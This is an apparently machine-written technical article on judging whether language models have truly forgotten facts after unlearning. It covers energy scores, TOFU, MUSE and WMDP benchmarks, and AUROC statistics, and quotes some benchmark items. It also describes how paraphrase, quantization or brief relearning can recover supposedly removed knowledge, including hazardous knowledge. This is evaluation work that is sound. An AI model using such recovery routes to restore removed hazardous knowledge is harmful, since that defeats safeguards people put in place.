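# Energy scores as a test of whether a language model still holds a fact after unlearning

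## What does it mean for a model to have forgotten a fact, and why look beyond its answers?

Machine unlearning is further training that aims to remove chosen knowledge from a model without retraining it from scratch. For large language models, that knowledge is usually a private person's details, a copyrighted text or hazardous technical information. Part of the demand comes from European data protection rules, which give people a right to have their data erased. A company that has trained a model on a record cannot simply delete it from the model, because training spreads the record's influence across the model's weights.

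The obvious way to check whether unlearning worked is to ask the model about the fact and read its answer. A newer check uses the energy score, a single number that summarises the model's logits. Logits are the raw numbers a model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before turning them into probabilities. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposed the score as an indicator of whether the knowledge is present at all. Whether such a score can show that unlearning worked depends on what we mean by "forgotten".

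### The sets and the retrained model

Researchers divide the data into three sets. The forget set contains the samples whose content the model should no longer retain. The retain set contains the rest of the training data, whose content the model should keep. The held-out set contains comparable samples that were not used in training, and it shows how the model behaves on content it never learned. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) assigned BBC news articles to the three sets at random, so that forget and held-out articles differ only in whether the model was trained on them.

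The cleanest way to make a model forget is to discard it and train a new one on the retain set alone. The retrained model never saw the forget set, so its responses to questions about that material show how a model that has forgotten it should behave. Lee and colleagues' standard is that the unlearned model should score about the same as the retrained one on any measure and any body of text. Retraining is too expensive to repeat for every deletion request, and Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, use the retrained model only as a reference for evaluation. For commercial models, even this reference is often unavailable, because nobody can cleanly separate what the model learned from the forget set from what it learned elsewhere.

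When asked about someone absent from its training data, a retrained model guesses, usually in good English. Unlearning can therefore fall short of this standard by removing too little or by doing damage beyond forgetting, such as making the model produce gibberish or confident false answers. This damage is usually called over-unlearning.

### One invented author, and three test beds

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a test bed that many studies of unlearning use. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, then fine-tuned existing models on the 4,000 pairs. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (40, 200 or 400 pairs). Because the authors do not exist, a model could only have learned about them from fine-tuning, and retraining a model without the forgotten authors takes only another short fine-tuning run.

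One question in the dataset is about the author Raven Marais: "What's next for Raven Marais in terms of their literary career?" In the true answer, Marais is still experimenting within a film-related genre and is interested in cinematic storytelling from different cultures. After fine-tuning, the open model Llama-2-7B reproduced answers from the dataset almost word for word, with an overlap score of 0.98 out of 1, so its reply about Marais was very probably close to the true answer. Maini and colleagues then ran two passes of an unlearning method that raises the model's error on the forget answers while keeping its predictions on the retain set near their old values. After that, the model replied, "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running..."

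The garbled reply is good evidence of damage to the model, but it doesn't show whether the model lost the fact or only the ability to state it. A model that had never been trained on text about Marais would have made up a plausible career instead of getting stuck on one word.

MUSE uses real text instead of invented people. Its forget sets are BBC articles collected after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. It tests separately whether a model can continue a passage verbatim and whether it can answer questions about the content.

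*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of multiple-choice questions, called WMDP, that test hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The test works on off-the-shelf models whose training data nobody has sorted, so there is no retrained model to compare with, and unlearning succeeds if the model's accuracy falls to the level of guessing. In Yang and colleagues' tests, one unlearning method lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology questions from 65% to 26%, where chance is 25%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, also fell from 59% to 49%.

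### How the methods work

Researchers have proposed many unlearning methods, including the following eight.

- Gradient ascent runs training backwards. It raises the loss on the forget answers, which makes their tokens less likely.
- GradDiff (gradient difference) does the same and adds ordinary training on the retain set.
- DPO (direct preference optimization) presents a refusal as the preferred reply and the true answer as the rejected one.
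- NPO (negative preference optimization) drops the preferred reply and pushes the true answer down relative to the original model, with a push that fades once the answer has become much less likely than it was.
- SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model as well, and corrects for length so that long answers do not dominate.
- WGA (weighted gradient ascent) weights each token by the probability the model still gives it, so tokens that have already become unlikely receive little further pressure.
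- SatImp (saturation and importance) adds a second weight that shrinks as a token nears certainty, which concentrates the pressure on tokens in between.
- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works inside the network. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, RMU pushes the hidden activations for forget text towards a fixed random vector and holds those for retain text near the original model's.

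The fading push in NPO makes it weaker than gradient ascent, which *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found removes the targeted data more strongly. It also makes NPO more stable, because gradient ascent has no natural stopping point and can keep damaging a model for as long as it runs.

Every method on the list except RMU acts on the probability of particular answer tokens. Of these, only DPO specifies a replacement answer. The others lower the probability of the true answer without limiting where that probability goes, so a model can end up very confident in some arbitrary other word. Yang and colleagues blame this missing limit for much of the gibberish and invention that follows.

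### What the usual measures read

The standard measures all start from a known answer. For example, another TOFU question is which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in, and the known answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction."

Answer probability is the probability the model gives to the exact wording of an answer $a$ to a question $q$, corrected for length. It equals $P(a|q)^{1/|a|}$, where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer.

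ROUGE, in the version TOFU uses, is the share of the true answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. It therefore gives credit for words that don't carry the fact. A model that replaces "Historical Fiction" with "Romance" and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged has the fact wrong but still matches eight of the ten words. This credit also helps explain why Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on TOFU answers before it had seen any of them.

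Extraction strength measures how much of the true answer the model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. A model that holds the fact firmly may need only the question, while one that has lost it may need everything up to "Historical". The score is higher when the model needs less of the answer.

The truth ratio asks whether the model still prefers the truth to a falsehood. Maini and colleagues take a paraphrase $\tilde{a}$ of the true answer, because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the original wording, and five false answers $\hat{a}$ built on the same template (Montenegro's genre is Romance, and so on). Then

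$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat{a}} P(\hat{a}|q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a}|q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}.$$

A low value means the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than the false ones. TOFU's main test compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with that in the retrained one, and counts the forgetting as good if a statistical test detects no difference. As TOFU points out, a model that has collapsed into producing random words can also pass, because it gives true and false answers similar, tiny probabilities.

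These measures can give different results for the same model. A model can start giving wrong answers while the probability it assigns to the true answer stays the same, which Maini and colleagues call an illusion of forgetting. In other cases, the probability drops but the true answer remains the most likely one, so the model keeps giving it.

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested the measures themselves. They prepared 30 models that had learned the 400 forget pairs in various forms and 30 that had trained on similar material without them, then checked how often each measure ranked a model with the knowledge above one without it. They also took models that counted as unlearned under a given measure and either quantized them, which rounds the weights to 4 bits, or had them relearn through a brief further round of training on the forget set. A score of 1 on the quantization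 test means that the measured knowledge does not rebound after rounding. On the relearning test, it means that the unlearned model recovers the material no faster than the retrained model learns it.

| Measure | Ranks knowing above unknowing models | Steady under quantization | Steady under relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
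| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |

Extraction strength performs best overall. The truth ratio is best at detecting knowledge, but models that pass its test for forgetting tend to relearn the material much faster than a model learning it for the first time. This ranking comes from one small model and one dataset, so it may not hold elsewhere. When *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran a similar comparison on a model that handles images as well as text, two word-overlap measures, BLEU and ROUGE, took the top two places.

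More forgetting on these measures does not mean better forgetting. Dorna and colleagues combined four of them into one score, on which the original model gets 0.00 and higher means less trace of the facts. The retrained model, which is truly ignorant of the facts because it never saw the forget set, gets only 0.31. SimNPO comes close to that at 0.32, while GradDiff overshoots it at 0.97.

### Three ways to hold a fact

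People use "the model still knows it" to mean at least three things. The model may state the fact when asked plainly. It may be possible to get the model to state it through different wording, a hostile prompt, a change to the weights that teaches it nothing, or a little retraining. Or the information may be encoded in the model's internal states, where a suitable tool could read it, whether or not any prompt can elicit it. A model that states a fact when asked plainly also holds it in the other two senses, but a model that doesn't state it may still hold it in one or both of them. Most of the trouble in evaluating unlearning comes from overlooking this.

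The clearest case is a technique, tested by Yang and colleagues, that involves no unlearning. It leaves the weights unchanged and puts six questions with refusals before the user's question, so that the model copies the pattern and declines. With 20 TOFU authors to protect, the model declined 77.8% of the questions it should have declined. When the researchers added a few ordinary questions with correct answers, the figure dropped to 31.4%. Every fact was still in the model, so a tester who tried only the first version would have wrongly reported forgetting in about three cases out of four.

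Changing the weights does not remove the problem. Dorna and colleagues cite work in which paraphrasing the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold. They also cite a case where quantizing a MUSE model reversed a favourable verdict on it. This is strong evidence that the information had survived, because rounding the weights gives a model no new information about the forget set. Recovery after training on the forget set is weaker evidence, because the training supplies the fact again. It suggests that something had survived only if the model recovers the fact faster than the retrained model learns it.

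An answer-based test shows whether a model can still answer plain questions about a fact, but only for the questions in the test. It cannot show whether some other approach would draw the fact out, because there are endless approaches to try. Maini and colleagues also point out that a model may simply abstain whenever a certain name comes up, and its "I don't know" replies look the same whether or not it still holds the fact. Answer probability and the truth ratio give a little more information than the printed text, but they too cover only a few sentences written in advance.

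The energy score (minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits) covers the whole vocabulary at each step, so nobody has to list the ways the fact might be worded. It needs one pass through the model and no generated text, whereas other methods of detecting leftover knowledge sample many answers to each question. It also gives a value for every sample, which can reveal uneven unlearning that an average would hide. Yang and colleagues found that even SatImp, which they call the previous state of the art, shifted the energy of some forget samples far more than others. A person who asks for deletion cares about one record, which may be among those whose energy barely changed.

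Tiwary and colleagues argue that a provider who honours a deletion request owes the user some evidence of it. They propose a different per-sample measure, the log-probability gap, which is how much less likely an answer has become under the unlearned model than under the original, averaged over the answer's tokens. Computing it requires both models and the answer's exact wording. Computing energy requires only the unlearned model, though in Yang and colleagues' TOFU experiments that model still reads the recorded answer token by token.

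However, both numbers come from the model's output layer, as its answers do. If the logits after the question about Raven Marais show no ready answer, the fact may be gone, or the model may still hold it but no longer be able to retrieve it in the usual way.

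## What does an energy score compute?

A language model often produces more than 100,000 logits at each step of an answer. The energy score combines them into one number, using a calculation that is also part of turning logits into probabilities.

### From logits to energy

Write $z_v$ for the logit of token $v$. The softmax function exponentiates every logit, which makes it positive, and then divides by the total so that the results sum to one:

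$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

The Gibbs distribution, which physicists use for a system that can be in many states, has the same shape. Each state has an energy, and states with lower energy are more likely. LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006), in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, used it for machine learning models, where the energy $E(x,y)$ measures how badly an answer $y$ fits an input $x$:

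$$P(y|x) = \frac{e^{-E(x,y)/T}}{\sum_{y'} e^{-E(x,y')/T}}.$$

The constant $T$ is the temperature, and a lower temperature concentrates the probability on the answers with the lowest energy. Softmax is this formula at $T = 1$, with each token's energy equal to minus its logit.

The free energy summarises all the tokens together. It equals minus the temperature times the logarithm of the denominator:

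$$E = -T \log \sum_v e^{z_v/T}.$$

This is the energy score, and "energy" on its own will mean this quantity from here on. At $T = 1$, taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log p(v) = z_v - \log \sum_u e^{z_u} = z_v + E.$$

The log-probability of any token is therefore its logit plus the energy.

Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens. If their logits are (8, 1, 0, 0), the exponentials are about 2981, 2.7, 1 and 1, which sum to about 2986. The energy is then about -8.00, and the top token has a probability of 0.998. If the logits are (0, 0, 0, 0), the exponentials sum to 4, the energy is -1.39 and every token has a probability of 0.25. The energy is higher in the second case, where the model has no preference, so a higher score means the model is less sure.

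The largest exponential usually dominates the sum, so the energy is usually close to minus the largest logit. It can fall below that value by at most the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 1.39 for four tokens and about 11.5 for 100,000.

Energy and top probability can give different signals when several continuations are good. LeCun and colleagues give the example of "the cat ate the", which "mouse" and "bird" complete equally well. If the logits are (8, 8, 0, 0), the top probability drops to 0.50, which suggests uncertainty, while the energy falls slightly to -8.69. Energy is low whenever at least one token has a high logit, even if other tokens also have high logits.

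Raising the temperature makes energy scores harder to tell apart. The energies of (8, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0) differ by 6.6 at $T = 1$, but by only 2.9 at $T = 10$. Most work on unlearning keeps $T = 1$.

The sign of the energy score varies between papers. Many plot negative energy, so a higher value means a more confident model. LeCun and colleagues' formula for free energy omits the leading minus sign.

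### From unfamiliar images to forgotten facts

The 2006 tutorial used energy as a common framework for many kinds of model. A system that only has to choose an answer can pick the one with the lowest energy without computing a probability. The tutorial also covered detection, where a system compares an energy with a threshold to decide, for instance, whether an image shows a face. LeCun and colleagues wrote that developers must train such a system so that its energy rises as an image looks less like a face. They also warned that energies come in arbitrary units, so two separately trained models may not share a scale.

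In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) tested whether the energy of ordinary image classifiers could identify out-of-distribution inputs, which are images unlike those in the training data. The classifiers had not been trained for this task. The common score for it was maximum softmax probability, the probability of the most likely class. Classifiers often give unfamiliar images a probability close to 1, when it should be low.

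Their argument against this score applies the identity above to the most likely class:

$$\log \max_v p(v) = z_{\max} + E.$$

For familiar images, the largest logit tends to be high and the energy low, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. In one example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, gave a top probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number. Their energies were -11.19 and -7.11, which are much easier to tell apart.

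The argument assumes that familiar images have low energy, and Liu and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. First, training raises the logit of the correct class, which tends to lower the energy. This isn't guaranteed, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities and so doesn't fix the overall level of the logits. Second, the Gibbs formula turns energies into a probability density over images, in which low-energy images are more likely. But ordinary classifier training never fits that density to the images, which weakens the second reason.

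Energy did better in experiments, though less clearly than the example suggests. Liu and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 classifier on six collections of unfamiliar images and set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. With maximum softmax probability, 51% of the unfamiliar images also passed, compared with 33% with energy. AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher energy than a random familiar one, rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six collections. With a classifier for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 75.5% to 79.6%. A rival score based on distances inside the network had a better AUROC than energy on both datasets, but unlike energy, it needs tuning and an extra classifier.

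Later work extended the score from images to text. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) used it to detect user requests that fit none of a dialogue system's categories, and found that it separated them from ordinary requests better than softmax scores did. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026), which ranks scientific hypotheses, makes a similar case for using the raw logits of language models. It argues that normalising over the whole vocabulary can compress the signal that distinguishes a well-supported continuation from a merely fluent one.

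Researchers have also used energy to make classifiers forget whole classes. *Don't Break the Boundary* (2026) computes energy from the logits of the retained classes only, then trains the classifier to raise that energy on samples from the forgotten class, so that they look unfamiliar.

Yang and colleagues applied the score to unlearning in language models. They treat each token position as a classification with the whole vocabulary as its classes, and the forgotten content takes the place of the unfamiliar images. They interpret low energy as a sign that the model can confidently produce an answer, and high energy as a sign that it has no such answer and picks its words largely at random.

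They also used the energy formula to show how gradient ascent and related methods can leave a model confident in a wrong word. These methods lower the log-probability of the true token, which is its logit plus the energy, so lowering either one counts as progress under the training loss. Suppose the logits are (8, 1, 0, 0) and the first token is the true one. Cutting its logit to 0 reduces its probability to 0.17 and raises the energy to -1.74. Raising the second token's logit to 14 instead reduces the true token's probability to 0.002, but lowers the energy to -14.00.

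Forget samples differ from unfamiliar images in an important way, even though the energy formula is the same for both. A photograph of a house number was never in the CIFAR-10 training data, whereas the language model was trained on the forget sample before further training changed its response. Good results on images therefore don't establish that energy tracks forgotten knowledge. Yang and colleagues support their reading with experiments and leave fuller theoretical guarantees to future work.

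### One number for a whole answer

An answer of $n$ tokens gives $n$ energies, $E_1$ to $E_n$, but a tester usually wants a single score for the whole answer. The simplest choice is the mean. *D$^2$HScore* (2025), a paper on detecting invented answers, includes mean energy among the methods it compares, averaging over all tokens at a temperature of 0.7.

The mean can understate a model's uncertainty about a fact, because most tokens in an answer are easy to predict. In "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", the model can predict nearly everything except the genre from the question and ordinary grammar. If each word is one token, and the energy is -8 at two uncertain positions and -20 at the other eight, the mean is -17.6. If the answer ran to 40 tokens with the same two uncertain positions, the mean would be -19.4, and the model would look surer of the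 fact only because the answer was longer.

Yang and colleagues therefore average only the $k$ highest token energies, with $k = 5$:

$$E(q,a) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} E_i.$$

In the example, this gives -15.2 for both the short and the long answer. *HD-NDEs* (2025) describes the extreme case, $k = 1$, for two other token scores, where the least certain token alone determines the score of the whole sentence.

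Yang and colleagues call their version length-invariant, but that holds only if the extra tokens in a longer answer are easy. A longer answer has more positions where the energy could be high by chance, so the average of its five highest energies tends to rise. If forget answers are systematically longer than retain answers, either pooling method can produce a difference unrelated to knowledge.

Yang and colleagues also have an unlearning method of their own, which trains a model to raise its energy on forget samples. They tested the choice of $k$ on a model trained this way, and the forget and retain samples stayed separate for $k$ = 2, 3 and 5. With $k = 5$, the highest negative energy among the forget samples was 15.63 and the lowest among the retain samples was 23.88.

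These figures don't quite fit the formula, however. Adding more positions to an average of the highest energies can only lower it or leave it unchanged, so the negative energy should rise or stay the same as $k$ grows. Instead, as $k$ goes from 2 to 5, it falls from 12.37 to 12.08 on average for forget samples and from 30.16 to 29.15 for retain samples. This would happen if the code averaged the $k$ lowest energies, at the positions where the model was most sure. Anyone reproducing the score should check whether the code uses the highest or lowest energies, since the two versions measure quite different things.

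### Whose words the model reads

The energy at a given position depends on the question and the tokens before that position, and not on the token that comes next. The formula therefore never uses the correct answer as a label, but computing the energy still requires a source for the earlier tokens.

A tester can feed in the recorded true answer, so that the model reads the true answer up to each position regardless of what it would have written itself. This takes a single pass, and scores are easier to compare because every model under test reads the same words. However, the recorded words can make later words easier to guess. After "the genre of Historical", the word "Fiction" is an easy guess even for a model that never learned anything about Montenegro. The real test of the fact is at the position just after "the genre of", which contributes only one of the energies in the pooled score.

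The alternative is to let the model write its own answer and score the logits at each step. This needs no recorded answer, so it also works on questions from real users. But the model's earlier words now affect its later energies. A model stuck repeating "running" may assign a high probability to another "running", and a model that has just made up the author's genre may assign high probabilities to the words that finish the sentence. Both would have low energies at those positions even if they retained no information about the author.

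Yang and colleagues train on recorded answers, but once the model is in use, they score the response it generates and replace it with a refusal if its energy exceeds a threshold. They derive the threshold from the original model's logits on the recorded answers, so they set it using a different model and different text from those they apply it to.

### Other scores for the same answer

Four other scores are alternatives to energy. Let $p_i(v)$ be the probability that the unlearned model assigns to token $v$ at position $i$, and let $a_i$ be the true token at that position.

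- Maximum softmax probability is $\max_v p_i(v)$. It needs neither the true answer nor the original model.
- Entropy is $-\sum_v p_i(v) \log p_i(v)$. It is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability widely. It also needs neither the true answer nor the original model.
- Answer log-likelihood is $\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_i \log p_i(a_i)$, the logarithm of TOFU's length-corrected answer probability. It needs the true answer but not the original model.
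- The log-probability gap is $\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_i \left[\log p_i^{0}(a_i) - \log p_i(a_i)\right]$, where $p_i^{0}$ comes from the original model. It needs both the true answer and the original model.

Energy needs neither, but it does need input text and a rule for pooling over positions, as do maximum softmax probability and entropy.

Suppose the original model's logits over the four-token vocabulary were (8, 1, 0, 0) at a single position, and the first token is the true one. The table compares the scores for four possible states of the model after unlearning.

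| Logits after unlearning | Energy | Top probability | Entropy | Log-probability of true token | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 1, 0, 0): no change | -8.00 | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0): no preference | -1.39 | 0.25 | 1.39 | -1.39 | 1.38 |
| (1, 8, 0, 0): sure of a wrong token | -8.00 | 0.998 | 0.01 | -7.00 | 7.00 |
| (8, 8, 0, 0): torn between two tokens | -8.69 | 0.50 | 0.70 | -0.69 | 0.69 |

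Energy, top probability and entropy are the same for the unchanged model and the model that is confident in a wrong token. Swapping two logits doesn't change these scores, because they don't depend on which token is true. The swap does change the log-likelihood and the gap. Those two also change when the model gives two tokens the same top probability, even though the true token is one of them.

Energy and maximum softmax probability can disagree, as the last row shows, but they may rarely do so in unlearning experiments. Yang and colleagues found that the two gave highly consistent results for a TOFU model unlearned with SatImp. It is therefore unclear how much of the advantage that Liu and colleagues found for energy on images carries over to unlearned language models.

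A log-probability is a logit plus the energy, so the gap at each position is the drop in the true token's logit plus the drop in the energy. The energy can therefore rise, fall or stay the same even when the gap is large. Tiwary and colleagues also describe versions of the gap that compare the two models' entropies or their whole probability distributions. They call the gap minus a threshold an "energy function", which is different from the free energy defined here.

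Scores that use the true answer are hard to interpret without knowing what value to expect from a model that has forgotten. *Compared to What?* (2026) measured the log-probability that models gave to the true city of people in a forget set. A GPT-2 model that had never learned these facts averaged -9.0, a probability of roughly one in 8,000, and a Qwen3 model averaged -11.4. Every model that had unlearned the facts gave the true city a far lower log-probability than these matched models did. The unlearned models were therefore avoiding the true city, but without the matched models for comparison, their scores would have looked like especially thorough forgetting.

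## How does AUROC test separability, and what should forgotten samples be compared with?

An energy of -15 means little by itself, because the usual range differs from model to model. Testers therefore compute energies for two groups of samples and report how well the score separates them. The usual summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. (The SEPS measure uses "separability" in another sense, for whether a model can forget one thing and recall another within a single prompt.)

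### Pairs of samples and the curve

Pick one forget sample and one retain sample at random. AUROC is the probability that the forget sample has the higher energy, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(E_f > E_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(E_f = E_r).$$

Suppose three forget samples have energies of -12, -15 and -27, and three retain samples have energies of -26, -29 and -30. The forget samples at -12 and -15 are higher than all three retain samples, and the one at -27 is higher than two of them. The forget sample is therefore higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.89. If the forget sample at -27 were at -26 instead, it would tie with a retain sample. The tie would count as half a pair, and the AUROC would be 0.94.

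AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and measuring that area gives the same number. If we label every sample above a threshold as forgotten, the true positive rate is the share of forget samples above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of retain samples above it. With a threshold of -20, the true positive rate is 2/3 and the false positive rate is 0. Lowering the threshold to -26.5 adds the retain sample at -26, so the false positive rate rises to 1/3. Lowering it again to -28 adds the last forget sample, so the true positive rate rises to 1. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold gives a stepped curve. Its height is 2/3 over the first third of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest, so the area under it is 2/9 + 6/9 = 8/9.

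An AUROC of 1 means some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means the score does no better than chance. An AUROC of 0 is also perfect separation, but in the opposite direction from what the tester expected. Someone who used negative energy in the example without reversing the comparison would report 0.11 instead of 0.89.

Reversals can also have causes other than sign conventions. For one GradDiff model, Tiwary and colleagues got an AUROC of 1.0 with the log-probability gap and 0.0 with the change in entropy. They had expected unlearning to raise entropy more on forget answers than on retain answers, but the opposite held for every pair of forget and retain answers. A model that has become very sure of wrong tokens would produce this pattern.

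AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding a constant to all of a model's energies, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves it unchanged, which makes it convenient for comparing models. But AUROC doesn't measure the size of the margin between the groups. In Yang and colleagues' model trained on the energy score, the closest forget and retain samples were 8.25 apart, so the AUROC was 1. It would still be 1 if the margin shrank to 0.01, but a slight rewording of the questions might then be enough to mix the groups.

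A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a particular threshold works. If a system refuses to answer above a fixed energy, that threshold must fall between the energies of the two groups, and a high AUROC shows only that a suitable threshold exists.

The sizes of the two groups don't affect AUROC either, though they matter in practice. TOFU's middle task has 200 forget samples and 3,800 retain samples. A threshold that catches 95% of the forget samples and 5% of the retain samples flags 190 of each, so half of the resulting refusals would be mistakes.

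### Ten facts that an average can miss

Suppose 190 of 200 forget samples have higher energies than every retain sample, while the energies of the other 10 are distributed exactly like those of the retain samples. The AUROC is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. The model may still hold ten facts just as it did before, although most readers would take that score for almost complete success. In TOFU, those ten could be half of what the model learned about one author.

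An AUROC of 0.975 can also come from a model in which unlearning raised the energy of every forget sample. If the energies of the forget and retain samples follow bell curves of the same width, this value means their averages are about 2.8 standard deviations apart. Many forget samples would still have lower energies than the highest retain samples.

The true positive rate at a low false positive rate distinguishes these cases. With the threshold set so that only 1% of retain samples exceed it, 95% of forget samples exceed it in the case with ten untouched samples, compared with about 67% in the case of the two bell curves. The rate shows how many individual forget samples score higher than nearly all retain samples, which is closer to what someone requesting deletion wants to know.

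However, this rate is higher for the model that left ten facts alone, so testers also need a list of the forget samples with the lowest energies. They can compare each listed sample's energy with its energy under the original model. If the energy has barely changed, the unlearning probably missed that sample, and it deserves a closer look with other tests. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) addresses this concern by auditing unlearning methods on the most vulnerable training samples instead of average ones.

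Setting a threshold at a 1% false positive rate requires many retain samples. With 200, the two highest energies set the threshold, so one unusual sample can move it a lot. TOFU has at least 3,600 retain samples for every task, so testers have little reason to use only a few hundred.

An AUROC near 0.5 is ambiguous too. The original model learned both sets, so their energies should be similar and the AUROC close to 0.5. A model that unlearning has badly damaged may have high energies on every question, which also gives an AUROC of about 0.5.

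AUROC can be misleading, as two of Tiwary and colleagues' gradient ascent runs on TOFU show. They computed it from changes between the original and unlearned models, such as the log-probability gap, instead of from energy, but the problem is the same. A 1-billion-parameter model trained to forget 20 authors reproduced none of the new content words in either the forget answers or the retain answers, and its AUROC was 0.56. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to forget 10 authors still reproduced 98% of those words in the forget answers and 99% in the retain answers, but its AUROC was 0.70. The model that had forgotten almost nothing therefore had the better score. Reporting the energies before and after unlearning, alongside performance on the retain set, would prevent this confusion.

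### How much an AUROC varies by chance

A different choice of test samples would give a slightly different AUROC. The Hanley-McNeil formula, a standard approximation, estimates the size of this error. For an AUROC of $A$, with $n_f$ forget samples and $n_r$ retain samples, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_f-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_r-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_f\,n_r}},$$

where $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ approximates the chance that two random forget samples both score higher than one retain sample, and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$ approximates the chance that one forget sample scores higher than two retain samples.

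With 200 samples in each group, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.016, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.87 to 0.93. With 40 in each group, the standard error is 0.036 and the range widens to 0.83 to 0.97. A small difference between two unlearning methods could therefore be due to chance.

The formula assumes that the samples are independent, but TOFU has 20 questions about each author, and a model that has forgotten an author's birthplace probably also has less confidence in its answers about the author's books. Suppose the energies of two questions about the same author have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of an average over 20 such questions is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times the variance for independent questions. Two hundred questions about ten authors therefore give only about as much information as 42 independent questions, and the standard error rises from 0.016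 to about 0.035. For TOFU's smallest task, with 40 questions about two authors, it would be around 0.08.

Testers should therefore calculate the AUROC's margin of error by author. One way is to draw ten forget authors at random from the ten available, allowing repeats, do the same for the retain authors, and compute the AUROC over all the drawn authors' questions. Testers repeat this a thousand times and report the range covering the middle 95% of the results. This breaks down for the smallest task, because two authors allow only three different draws. Two authors are also too few for any statistical method to show much about how unlearning works on other people.

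These standard errors describe how the AUROC would change with other authors. They don't include the effect of rerunning the unlearning with a different random seed, which can also change the result. A provider who has to delete ten particular people's records doesn't need to generalise to other people, so the list of samples with the lowest energies matters more to them than the standard error.

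Choosing a score after seeing the results also inflates the AUROC. For each unlearning method, Tiwary and colleagues compute the log-probability gap and three variants of it, and report the highest of the four AUROCs. If the four statistics were independent and uninformative, the highest AUROC would still average about 0.53 with 200 independent samples in each group and 0.57 with 40. The real statistics overlap heavily, so the inflation is probably smaller. It can't explain the many reported values close to 1, but it could explain a value like 0.56. Choosing the statistic on one set of authors and testing it on another would remove this inflation.

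### Retained samples or unseen ones

Comparing forget samples with retain samples shows whether the model now assigns them different energies. The original model was trained on both, so if the samples are otherwise alike, any difference must come from the unlearning.

In MUSE's Books test, the forget set contains the Harry Potter novels and the retain set contains articles from a fan wiki, so a score might separate dialogue-heavy fiction from encyclopedia entries before any unlearning. Computing the AUROC on the original model is a simple way to check for this, since a value far from 0.5 means the groups differed from the start. MUSE's News test largely avoids this problem by assigning articles to the sets at random.

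Comparing forget samples with held-out samples shows whether forgotten data now look like data the model never saw. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) defines success by this comparison, requiring that an attacker be unable to tell forget examples from examples the model never saw. The attacker uses membership inference, which means predicting from a model's behaviour whether a sample was in its training data. This usually relies on models having a lower loss on text they trained on.

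The two comparisons give different results for the same model. The table shows roughly what to expect if higher energy reflects less familiarity.

| State of the model | Forget against retain | Forget against held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | About 0.5 | Well below 0.5 |
| Retrained without the forget set | Above 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Over-unlearned on the forget set alone | Close to 1 | Well above 0.5 |
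| Equally damaged on everything | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |

Both comparisons are needed to separate all four cases. Comparing forgotten samples only with retain samples can't distinguish the original model from the one with damage everywhere, and that damaged model looks the same as the retrained one if only held-out samples are used. Both values in the over-unlearned row could be lower in practice, because a model that is sure of wrong tokens may have low energy on the forget set.

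Held-out samples have to resemble the forget samples in everything except whether the model was trained on them. When no suitable held-out set exists, testers can write one. To test what an outsider could detect, Tiwary and colleagues took the forget questions and replaced the names and details with those of invented authors who appear nowhere in the training data, keeping the style and length the same. They then checked the match on the retrained model, whose training data included neither group of authors. The 95% range for its AUROC included 0.5 at all three model sizes, which suggests that the new questions were a fair match.

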